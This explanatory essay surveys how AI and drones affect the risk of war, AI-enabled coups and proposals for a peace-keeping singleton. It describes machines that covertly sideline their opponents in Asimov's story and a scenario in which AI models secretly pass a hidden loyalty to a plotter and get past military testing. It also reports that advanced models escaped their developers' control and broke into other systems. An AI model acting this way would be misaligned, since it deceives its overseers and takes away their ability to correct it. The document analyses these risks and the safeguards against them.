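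Drones have not kept casualties low for either side in Ukraine. They cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides, Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. The article's headline figure comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which says its drones killed or severely wounded that many Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. By Ukrainian figures, drones caused about 70% of Russian casualties in September. These are one side's wartime claims, and Ukrainian units have a reason to report as many hits as possible because they can exchange points earned for verified hits for equipment. The ministry says it has each hit on video.

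The war killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths in the world, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). The same data show eight conflicts between states that year, up from two in 2023 and the most since the records began in 1946. These figures are hard to reconcile with any claim that new technology is already making the world more peaceful, but they don't show that drones or AI made war more likely, because much else changed over the same period.

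Leaders decide whether to fight before they know how hard the war will be, so a false belief that war will be easy can be as dangerous as war that really is easy. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed yet again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI. If so, anyone who expected AI to bring a quick, easy victory from the air was wrong.

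In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak consider whether AI could reduce what a state loses by attacking, create new opportunities for a state it has made stronger, prompt a preventive war, cause social upheaval that leaders try to deflect by attacking someone abroad, cause accidents, or give bad advice. They think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and other safeguards limit the risk. This is more reassuring about the great powers than about other countries, because nuclear deterrence does little to protect a small country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

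### Would growth and trade make war less worthwhile?

AI could also make war less attractive by making countries richer. Suppose two countries, each with an economy of 1,000, dispute an island worth 10. A war that destroyed 1% of each economy would cost each country 10, as much as the island is worth. If both economies grew tenfold and the island's value stayed the same, the war would cost each country 100. Much modern wealth also depends on skills and business relationships, which an invader cannot easily seize.

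The argument is weaker if growth also raises the value of what a war could win. A factory that makes AI chips becomes more worth seizing as AI becomes more valuable, and permanent military dominance could be worth more than any island. Some governments also want territory for reasons unrelated to money, and may want it just as much when they are rich.

Trade should restrain states in a similar way, since a war interrupts it. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that pairs of countries that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to trade, because countries on good terms also trade more. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in 2008 that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but trade with the rest of the world made it more likely, apparently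 because a country with many partners depends less on any one of them.

Dependence can also be a reason to fight. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. In 1941 Japan got most of its oil from the United States, and the American embargo that summer helped persuade Japanese leaders to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and attack Pearl Harbor. Trade does much less to restrain a government that expects to be cut off than one that expects trade to continue.

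If AI and robots let countries make at home what they now import, this restraint would weaken. Suppose lost trade accounts for 0.08 of A's 0.10 cost of war in the original example, and 0.10 of B's 0.15. Without that trade, the costs fall to 0.02 and 0.05, and the range of settlements shrinks from 0.25 to 0.07. But neither country could then threaten to cut off the other's supplies, which would remove one of the reasons Japan had for going to war in 1941. Countries are also a long way from self-sufficiency in AI itself, since hardly any can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

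Rulers also depend on their own citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and citizens can refuse. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who had to bear the burdens of a war would hesitate to agree to one. A government that lived off the output of machines and fought with drones would need less cooperation from its citizens. Governments with large oil revenues are an imperfect comparison, but many of them tax their citizens lightly and are only weakly accountable to them.

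The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann sees an early version of this in drones. In CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, he says drones give a leader more centralised control over military force, so they appeal to autocrats who distrust their own armies and may want to use drones at home. But even an automated army needs engineers, mechanics and suppliers, and for now every major economy needs its workers.

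### Economic shocks and civil war

There is better evidence that falling incomes can start a civil war. The effect is difficult to measure because fighting also damages the economy. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, addressed this by studying rainfall in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Drought reduces incomes where most people farm, but civil war does not affect rainfall. So if conflict is more common after dry years, lower incomes are a plausible cause.

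Miguel and colleagues found that a drop of five percentage points in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by half, so a 20% risk would become 30%. One common explanation is that people with little income give up less by joining a rebellion. Another is that a government with less revenue finds it harder to keep order or buy off its opponents.

Later work made the result less certain. In a 2011 comment, also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone objected that the original study used year-to-year changes in rainfall. If rainfall rises from its normal level of 100 to 130 in one wet year and then returns to 100, it has fallen by 23% even though there has been no drought. Ciccone argued that the result came from wet years like this, and that the link disappeared in newer data.

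Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their findings held when they used the level of rainfall instead. They agreed that rainfall had become a weaker guide to growth since 2000, so the method is less useful for recent years. NBER's *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War* reports that the relationship is also weaker outside sub-Saharan Africa, where fewer people depend on rain for their crops.

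The research somewhat supports the hope that AI could prevent civil wars by making poor countries richer, or by helping governments get money to farmers quickly when the rains fail. It also suggests that AI could be dangerous if it destroys jobs faster than new ones appear. But the behavior of African farmers who lost a harvest in the 1980s is a weak basis for predicting what unemployed office workers in a rich country would do. Rich countries have welfare systems and strong police forces, and civil wars there are very rare.

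### Leaders who gain more from war than their people

A leader can gain from a war that leaves the country worse off. Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* assumes that one person in each country decides whether to fight, and that this leader may get a larger share of the gains than of the losses. The leader's political bias, *B*, is the share of the gains divided by the share of the losses. A leader with a *B* of 1 is unbiased and faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country.

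Suppose country 1 has wealth *w*<sub>1</sub>, country 2 has wealth *w*<sub>2</sub>, and country 1 would win a war with probability *p*. War costs each country a fraction *C* of its own wealth, and the winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's. The leader of country 1 wants war if

*B* × *p* × *G* × *w*<sub>2</sub> > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × *w*<sub>1</sub>.

For example, let both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, with *C* at 0.1 and *G* at 0.2. Each country can expect to gain 10 from a war and lose 20, so both should avoid it. But suppose the leader of country 1 owns 5% of its wealth and would keep 20% of anything it captured, a bias of 4. The leader expects to gain 20% of 10, which is 2, and to lose 5% of 20, which is 1. The leader would therefore profit, on average, from a war that makes the country poorer.

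Country 2 can still avoid war by paying country 1. The leader of country 1 would also keep 20% of any payment, so a payment of 5 is worth as much to the leader as war. Country 2, which has an unbiased leader, expects a net loss of 10 from fighting, so it will pay up to 10 to prevent it.

If AI halves the cost of war to 5 for each country, the leader of country 1 expects to gain 2 and lose only 0.75, and so will not accept a payment below 6.25. Country 2 expects a net loss of 5 from war and will not pay more than that to avoid it. They fight, although both countries would still be better off at peace. Cheaper war and biased leaders are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

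Better advice does not help here, because both leaders already know the odds, the costs and each other's interests. A perfectly accurate AI adviser would tell the leader of country 1 that he or she would gain from war, and a perfectly loyal AI negotiator would demand a payment of at least 6.25. Payments also prevent war only if the agreement is binding. Jackson and Morelli show that even two unbiased countries may fight if one can take the money and attack anyway.

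Citizens may even want a leader who is more inclined to fight than they are, because if rivals can pay to avoid war, a leader known to like fighting can extract more from them. In the model, at least one of the two countries always chooses such a leader, and when the countries are unsure how rich and strong their rivals will be, this choice sometimes leads to war. A government could similarly gain by giving its AI delegate a stronger preference for war than its people have, which is another form of the extortion that binding commitments make possible.

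Bias can also favour peace. An elected leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this accountability, more than shared values, could explain why democracies rarely fight each other. They admit that the model is crude. Nobody can look up a leader's bias, and the measure combines money, glory and the hope of re-election.

Pride can have a similar effect even without private profit. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that leaders may refuse to give up any sovereignty, even when the coordination they need requires it, because they believe in the cause or fear looking unpatriotic.

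AI might do more good by informing the people who would lose from a war. Legislators and voters could use it to estimate their losses and to check a government's claims. Forethought suggests AI tools that would let citizens scrutinise their institutions in detail without exposing sensitive information. Such tools could lower a leader's bias by making it harder to hide who profits. But the most biased leaders have the most reason to ban these tools, and usually the power to do so.

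### Why tools for peace may arrive late

Even well-meaning governments may spend too little on tools for peace, because the benefits go to everyone. Suppose an AI monitoring system costs 30 and the added safety is worth 10 to each of 20 countries. The total benefit is 200, but no country gains enough to pay for the system alone. By contrast, an army would readily buy an AI targeting system that costs 30 and is worth 40 to it.

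Military uses also need only one government's agreement, while a mediator or shared inspection system needs at least two governments to agree on who builds it, who runs it and what it may access. Diplomats have good reason to be careful, because such a system could leak their secrets and a failed experiment during peace talks could do lasting harm.

Money and orders from the top do not guarantee quick adoption either. The White House wants the US armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, but *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study. The armed forces may therefore have a smaller lead in AI than their funding suggests, but a foreign ministry with less money and no such orders is unlikely to overtake them.

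Waiting could be harmful. If weapons that make war cheaper spread five years before trusted ways to verify limits on them, countries will spend those years with narrower bargaining ranges and no better means of finding a settlement. A few rich countries or foundations could shorten the gap by paying for the shared tools. In the example, three countries that split the cost would pay 10 each and just break even.

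### Fabricated evidence and attacks by third parties

People outside a dispute may want it to get worse. They could fabricate a video of a massacre or a recording of a general ordering an attack. In March 2022 someone circulated a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was clumsy, and he denied it within hours, but better fakes are now easy to make, and in a crisis there may be less time to refute them.

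Fakes also make real evidence less useful. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has attacked a border village, and that a video would appear 90% of the time if the attack were real. If 1% of false rumours come with a convincing fake, a video raises the government's estimate to 91%. If 20% do, a video raises it to only 33%. A leader might then dismiss a real video of an attack, or of the rival's troops going home. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) warns that disinformation of this kind undermines the communication that rivals rely on in a crisis.

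A third party can make a cyberattack look like someone else's work. In 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Perry World House and RAND, explains that covert attacks weaken deterrence because a state cannot threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. If an attacker would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation, the threat works only if the chance of being identified is above 20%.

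AI could help investigators trace such attacks, but it could also help attackers plant more convincing false clues. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. In the worst case, a government confidently blames an innocent rival and retaliates, and the rival sees this as an unprovoked attack.

### Armed groups

Armed groups can buy or copy what armies develop. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. In 2025 journalists reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, though the number of attacks had risen well before that. So far, these groups have gained human skill rather than AI.

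To judge how AI might change this, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the number of attempted terrorist attacks by their success rate and the harm each successful attack does. They think AI will probably increase the number of attempts and the success rate by helping people plan. They are less sure it will increase the harm per attack, because planning does not remove the physical difficulty of carrying one out. They judge only the direction of each change, not its size. As an illustration, if attempts and the success rate each rose by half, the expected harm would rise by 125% even if successful attacks were no worse.

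Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, considers mass-casualty weapons in the hands of small groups a greater danger from advanced AI than war between great powers. This is hard to prevent in biology, where many AI tools are dual use, meaning they can serve harmful ends as readily as good ones. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 publicly available tools, examined 57 of the most advanced, and gave 13 of those their highest level of concern. Many of the riskiest are fully open source, so anyone can use them and they can't be recalled.

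Small wars can also draw in large countries. Six outside states are involved in Sudan's civil war, and India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power backers. No such conflict led to open war between the superpowers during the Cold War, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to constant management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders had hours to decide and direct lines to each other, and they could deny responsibility for what their allies did. Faster, more autonomous weapons could leave leaders less time and make such denials harder.

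### Cartels and plotters

A cartel has much the same problems as two governments negotiating a treaty. Its members have to agree on terms, keep them secret and catch anyone who cheats. Cartels often collapse because members quietly sell more than their share. Proposing to fix prices is also risky, because the company approached may report it.

The tools that help governments could also solve these problems for a cartel. A confidential mediator could ask each company whether it would join and reveal the answers only if all of them said yes. A confidential auditor could check the companies' sales without revealing their customer lists. Here people set out to break the law and AI helps them trust one another, whereas the trading programs learn to collude by themselves.

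Forethought, which supports building coordination tools, lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among their possible uses. It also worries that AI companies could collude against the rest of society. Criminals may gain the most from a secret and reliable go-between, because honest people already have contracts, courts and public meetings. Forethought still expects the benefits to outweigh the harms if developers choose the right designs, partly because better coordination would also help everyone else resist the plotters. It doesn't estimate the size of either, and a coup could do more harm than a great many good agreements could offset.

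### Safeguards and their limits

Privacy is the hardest part of the problem. Governments and companies can use the tools for surveillance if outsiders can see too much, and criminals can use them to collude if everything is hidden. Forethought suggests filters that control who can see which data, but is not sure how best to balance these risks. Requiring providers to keep records that a court can open would deter some cartels, but spies would try to exploit the same access, and two hostile governments would probably refuse to use a mediator whose records a foreign judge could read.

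It may be easier to limit what a tool can do than to watch how people use it. Anybody could use a general-purpose negotiator, including a price-fixing cartel, but a cartel would have little use for a system that only verifies missile counts. However, narrow tools help with fewer disputes, and determined plotters could build a general one from an open model.

Digital signatures could help against fabricated evidence. A camera can attach one to show when it took a picture and whether anyone has altered it since. But most witnesses will not have such a camera, so unsigned videos may still be real, and someone can use a signing camera to record a staged scene. Governments can also agree beforehand to check alarming evidence with each other before acting on it, though a government looking for an excuse to attack will not wait for that check.

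Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House and RAND, propose an "AI cartel", a club of leading states and AI companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Governments could encourage companies to join by paying more for approved systems and shutting others out of their markets. Like any cartel, the club could serve its members at the expense of outsiders. It would also do little about armed groups that use models no member controls.

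Kempkey and colleagues recommend looking for measures that reduce several dangers at once, such as giving leaders more time to decide, improving the information they rely on and slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities. More time is probably the most useful, because it helps against fake videos, disguised cyberattacks and faulty warnings. None of these safeguards would stop a leader who understands the situation perfectly and expects to gain from a war.

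AI can support peace only if leaders gain more from peace than from war, and AI does not make aggression cheaper or help those who profit from disorder. As of December 2026, drones have not made large wars cheap, but many leaders can still pass the costs of war on to others, and most safeguards against misuse are only proposals.

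## Who would control a system that keeps the peace

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers called the Machines run the economy of a united Earth, and war has ended. In 2052 the elected head of the world government, Stephen Byerley, learns that the Machines have begun to make small mistakes, which have harmed people and companies linked to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects its members of ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to suppress the group. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity cannot do without them, so they are sidelining their opponents, and they keep this secret to avoid resistance.

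A system that keeps the peace could fail in three ways. It might not work, people might lose the power to refuse it, or they might lose that power without knowing. Asimov's Machines bring peace and plenty because the story assumes that a planner could know enough to run an economy. But voters cannot get rid of them, because anyone who organises against them loses influence first. Byerley learns this only because Calvin works it out. Good results make the loss of the power to refuse harder to notice, since people who are safe and well fed have little reason to check who is in charge.

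### The argument for a single power

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. That body can stop any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another.

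Applied to war, the argument runs like this:

1. States often fight because nobody can enforce a settlement between them, or because they disagree about who would win.
2. A singleton could enforce any settlement, and nobody would doubt the result of fighting it.
3. States would therefore have little reason to fight each other or to keep large armies.
4. AI could make a singleton possible, by giving one group a lead that nobody else can close or by making surveillance much more effective.

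Bostrom counts an end to dangerous arms races among the main advantages of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He thinks one will more likely than not form eventually, but says it could be good, bad or neutral.

### What could go wrong on the way and afterwards

An attempt to become dominant could provoke a preventive war. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton by force would be risky if its opponents were powerful. States could instead create one by agreement, but the strongest state would then have to keep its promises of restraint as it grew stronger.

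The decisive lead might also never appear. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what could happen once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. The first possibility it lists is "not much", because progress slows and competitors soon catch up. The world would then have run the risks of a race for dominance without getting the promised peace.

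Even a successful singleton would end only some kinds of violence. Most armed conflicts already take place inside states. A singleton could crush a rebellion, but the same weapons and surveillance would work as well against peaceful protesters. Governments can also kill huge numbers of people by mistake, even in peacetime. Around 1960, the Chinese government's economic policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions.

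Other countries limit the damage from such mistakes. Bostrom points out that a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or import better ideas and technology. Its neighbours may invade, or their success may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. An essay for the Cato Institute adds that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it, and that voters would understand its policies even less than they understand their own countries' policies.

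Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within itself. Regions with different laws could then learn from each other's mistakes. But they would stay independent only as long as the singleton allowed it.

### Could a bad order last?

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government might last a very long time. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the worst totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly brief. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Chinese life became much more normal after Mao's death. He asks whether totalitarianism is bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

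Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime outlasts its founder only if the next leaders are equally committed. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall badly behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no such rivals. He therefore considers any move towards world government the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the main technological one.

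AI might help solve the problem of succession. A Forethought paper on "lock-in" argues that AGI could perfectly preserve a detailed description of someone's values far into the future. A dictator with such a system would not need a loyal heir to carry on his values.

Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of collapse make a large difference to how long it is likely to last. If the risk is 3%, the regime has an even chance of falling within 23 years. If AI and the absence of rivals cut the risk to 0.1%, the regime has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

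In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He called this a guess, and he made it long before modern AI. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could be used as an excuse to create such a government. A reader of his 2005 post replied that a world government would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. That would help somewhat, but a government can also justify them by pointing to enemies at home, as Stalin did.

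Whether a singleton would be worth the risk depends partly on how often terrible wars would otherwise happen and how well people recover from them. Suppose a ruinous war follows every 200 years of peace on average, and recovery takes 50 years. The world then spends 50 of every 250 years, or 20% of the time, recovering. If a year of tyranny is as bad as a year of recovery, a permanent singleton is better only if its chance of being tyrannical is below 20%. If such wars come after 1,000 years of peace, the limit is about 5%. A war that could kill everyone would raise the limit, because nobody would recover from it.

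### Peace on whose terms?

In Fearon's model, a state that commands an unbeatable system can dictate the terms of peace. In the original example, A had a 60% chance of winning, so B could insist on at least a quarter of the prize. If AI makes A certain to win, B would win nothing by fighting and still end up 0.15 worse off. The risk of war is then zero, because B's best option is to give up the whole prize.

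Peace researchers, following Johan Galtung, use "negative peace" for the absence of violence between groups and "positive peace" for conditions that go further, such as cooperation and justice. A useful test of a system that enforces peace is whether people would have reason to accept its terms if they could refuse them. They might accept borders they dislike in exchange for safety, a voice in changing the rules and protection from whoever runs the system. Acceptance also makes peace more durable, because if people comply only out of fear, war could follow the first time enforcement fails.

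### Replacing people who might refuse

A system built to keep the peace could also help someone seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove people who might refuse an illegal order.

Suppose a president needs 20 officers to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 1%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of the officers, that chance rises to 33%, and if they replace all 20, nobody is left to refuse. Real officers influence one another, so a single refusal may spread or frighten the others into obeying. Plotters also don't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

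An AI system might be openly loyal to one leader. For example, a government under threat of war might rush to deploy robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The loyalty might also be secret:

1. The head of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey only him or her.
2. These systems secretly make the company's next model loyal to the same person.
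3. Each model passes the loyalty on when it helps to build its successor.
4. The armed forces test the latest model, find nothing wrong and use it to control their weapons.

A small group could also keep the most powerful AI to itself and might use it to plan a coup, hack into military systems or build weapons in secret. Forethought expects the danger to be greatest when one project is far ahead, because outsiders would struggle to check its work. A singleton created through AI would probably begin with such a lead.

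People could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets have served people fairly well largely because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, companies gain money and influence, which they can use to change laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people. Citizens might still vote, but politicians would have less reason to listen to them. This loss of control would be harder to detect than a coup because no single step looks like a seizure of power.

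### Proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the right precautions could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels. Their main proposals are:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties.
- Nobody should command enough military AI to stage a coup alone. Important orders could need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges.
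- Armed forces should use AI from several independent developers.
- Outside auditors should examine models, their training data and the code used to train them for hidden loyalties.
- Developers should tell legislators from all major parties what their most powerful systems can do, and share access with them where this is safe.
- Governments should avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

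It is hard to write rules that work in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about which orders are legal. A rule strict enough to prevent every coup might also stop AI from doing useful work. A powerful leader could also remove some of the safeguards. Forethought replies that a leader could not remove all of them alone, and that even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards now, because they do not yet know who would benefit without them.

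An AI that refuses a general's illegal order could be a better check on human abuse than a frightened young soldier. However, it would also be judging for itself what the law requires, which gives the AI some power.

Researchers are beginning to measure how models respond to people who want more power. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how much a model helps users who seek to shift power, and whether this depends on who is asking and in which language. It cites earlier research which found that eight models favoured democratic values, but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when people addressed them in Mandarin.

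### Ways to divide control

One alternative to a singleton is several rival AI systems, so that none can dominate. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that AI companies were competing to persuade Washington, some arguing that safety comes from spreading powerful AI and others that it comes from containing it. Spreading it preserves the outside checks that Bostrom describes, but it leaves the usual causes of war in place and would give more people access to dangerous abilities.

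Inside a country, the benefit of having several AI systems depends on whether they can stop one another. Suppose one developer supplies all of an army's AI, and there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden loyalty to a plotter. If five developers each supply a fifth instead, each system might carry the same 10% risk, independent of the others. A plotter who needs most of the force would then need at least three of the five systems to have the hidden loyalty, and the chance of that is below 1%. But if one fifth is enough because the other systems cannot react in time, the risk rises to 41%.

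Several governments could instead share control of one system. Suppose five governments hold keys to a system that can defeat any army. Each has an 80% chance of approving a justified intervention and a 20% chance of approving an abuse, and they decide independently.

| Keys needed | Chance that a justified intervention goes ahead | Chance that an abuse goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% |
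| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring three keys seems like a good compromise only if the governments holding them vote independently. If three allies always vote together, the chance of an abuse goes back up to 20%. Requiring all five keys prevents most abuses but also protects any key holder that starts a war. The UN Security Council has this problem because each of its five permanent members has a veto. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine.

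The system could have a narrow mandate, such as shooting down only missiles and aircraft that cross a border without permission. It could not arrest anyone or occupy a capital, so it would be much less useful to a dictator. But it also would not stop civil wars, repression or many ground invasions. The limits are much safer if they are built into the hardware. A machine that can defeat every army but has orders to attack only invaders could be used to rule the world if someone changed its orders. Even a purely defensive shield gives power to anyone who can switch it off over a particular country.

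The parties could also keep the right to withdraw the system's powers. If one state can leave at any time, it may do so as soon as it is strong enough to win a war, which brings back the commitment problem. A notice period helps if it gives the other states enough time to rearm. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. But if the system went wrong, a notice period of several years would leave people stuck with it.

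The system's powers could instead expire unless the parties renew them. This works only if people can manage without the system. The citizens in Asimov's story would go hungry if they switched off the Machines, so a legal right to do so would be of little use to them. Governments could keep some forces of their own and practise running their defences without the AI, although they could also use those forces to fight each other.

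All four arrangements offer less stability than a singleton could, but they make a bad system easier to notice, resist or replace. Combining them seems wiser than relying on any one. A shield with narrow powers, several key holders and an expiry date would leave some wars possible, but its failure would be much easier to survive than a singleton's.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leading figures in the AI industry argued publicly about whether people should hand power to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the issue in an October lecture at Harvard, which he published the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He writes for himself, not for OpenAI. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry widely expect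 AI to take increasing control of governments and companies, mostly because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject this view.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an unnamed employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. He saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, because he feared that everyone would die otherwise. One anonymous remark cannot show how common this opinion is, though Teslo says she often heard similar remarks in San Francisco.

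The argument became more personal on 25 November, when Mills reported that some Anthropic employees favoured a handover in many cases. The people involved took these positions:

- **Alexandr Wang**, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".
- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's CEO, had said earlier in November that he wanted people to have agency over the future.
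- **Anthropic** said that it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight, and that its CEO, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control.
- **Amodei** wrote on X that handing government to AI would be "a terrible idea", as Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported. He had mixed views about letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also thought that society might need to limit how independently AI builds more powerful AI.
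- **Mustafa Suleyman**, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei's criticism of rival CEOs for repeating slogans about human control.

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that these rivals were not "actually doing anything different in their products". All of these executives sell AI, and Anthropic had gone public a week earlier.

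In public, they all oppose government by AI. They differ more on how much AI should do by itself, and keeping the peace shows how hard that limit is to set. Shooting down a missile is a task, but deciding which country is the aggressor, and how severely to punish it, is closer to governing. An AI with only seconds to act may have to do both. Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks on AI.

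The slogans also don't specify which people would be in control. AI would still be under human control if a dictator commanded a perfectly obedient robot army. Preventing that requires limits on the people who give the orders as well as on the machines.

Current AI would be a poor choice for either arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that advanced models had escaped their control and broken into other systems. The Harvard Crimson reported that this involved hundreds of OpenAI's test agents in July alone. A company that cannot reliably contain its test agents is not ready to supply an army that nobody can defeat, even though these incidents do not show that the models were seeking political power.

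An AI system can safely enforce peace only if it is reliable, rivals trust it and the people who control it remain accountable to those it governs. As of December 2026, none of these conditions holds for a system that powerful, and most of the safeguards that might keep the people in control accountable are only proposals.
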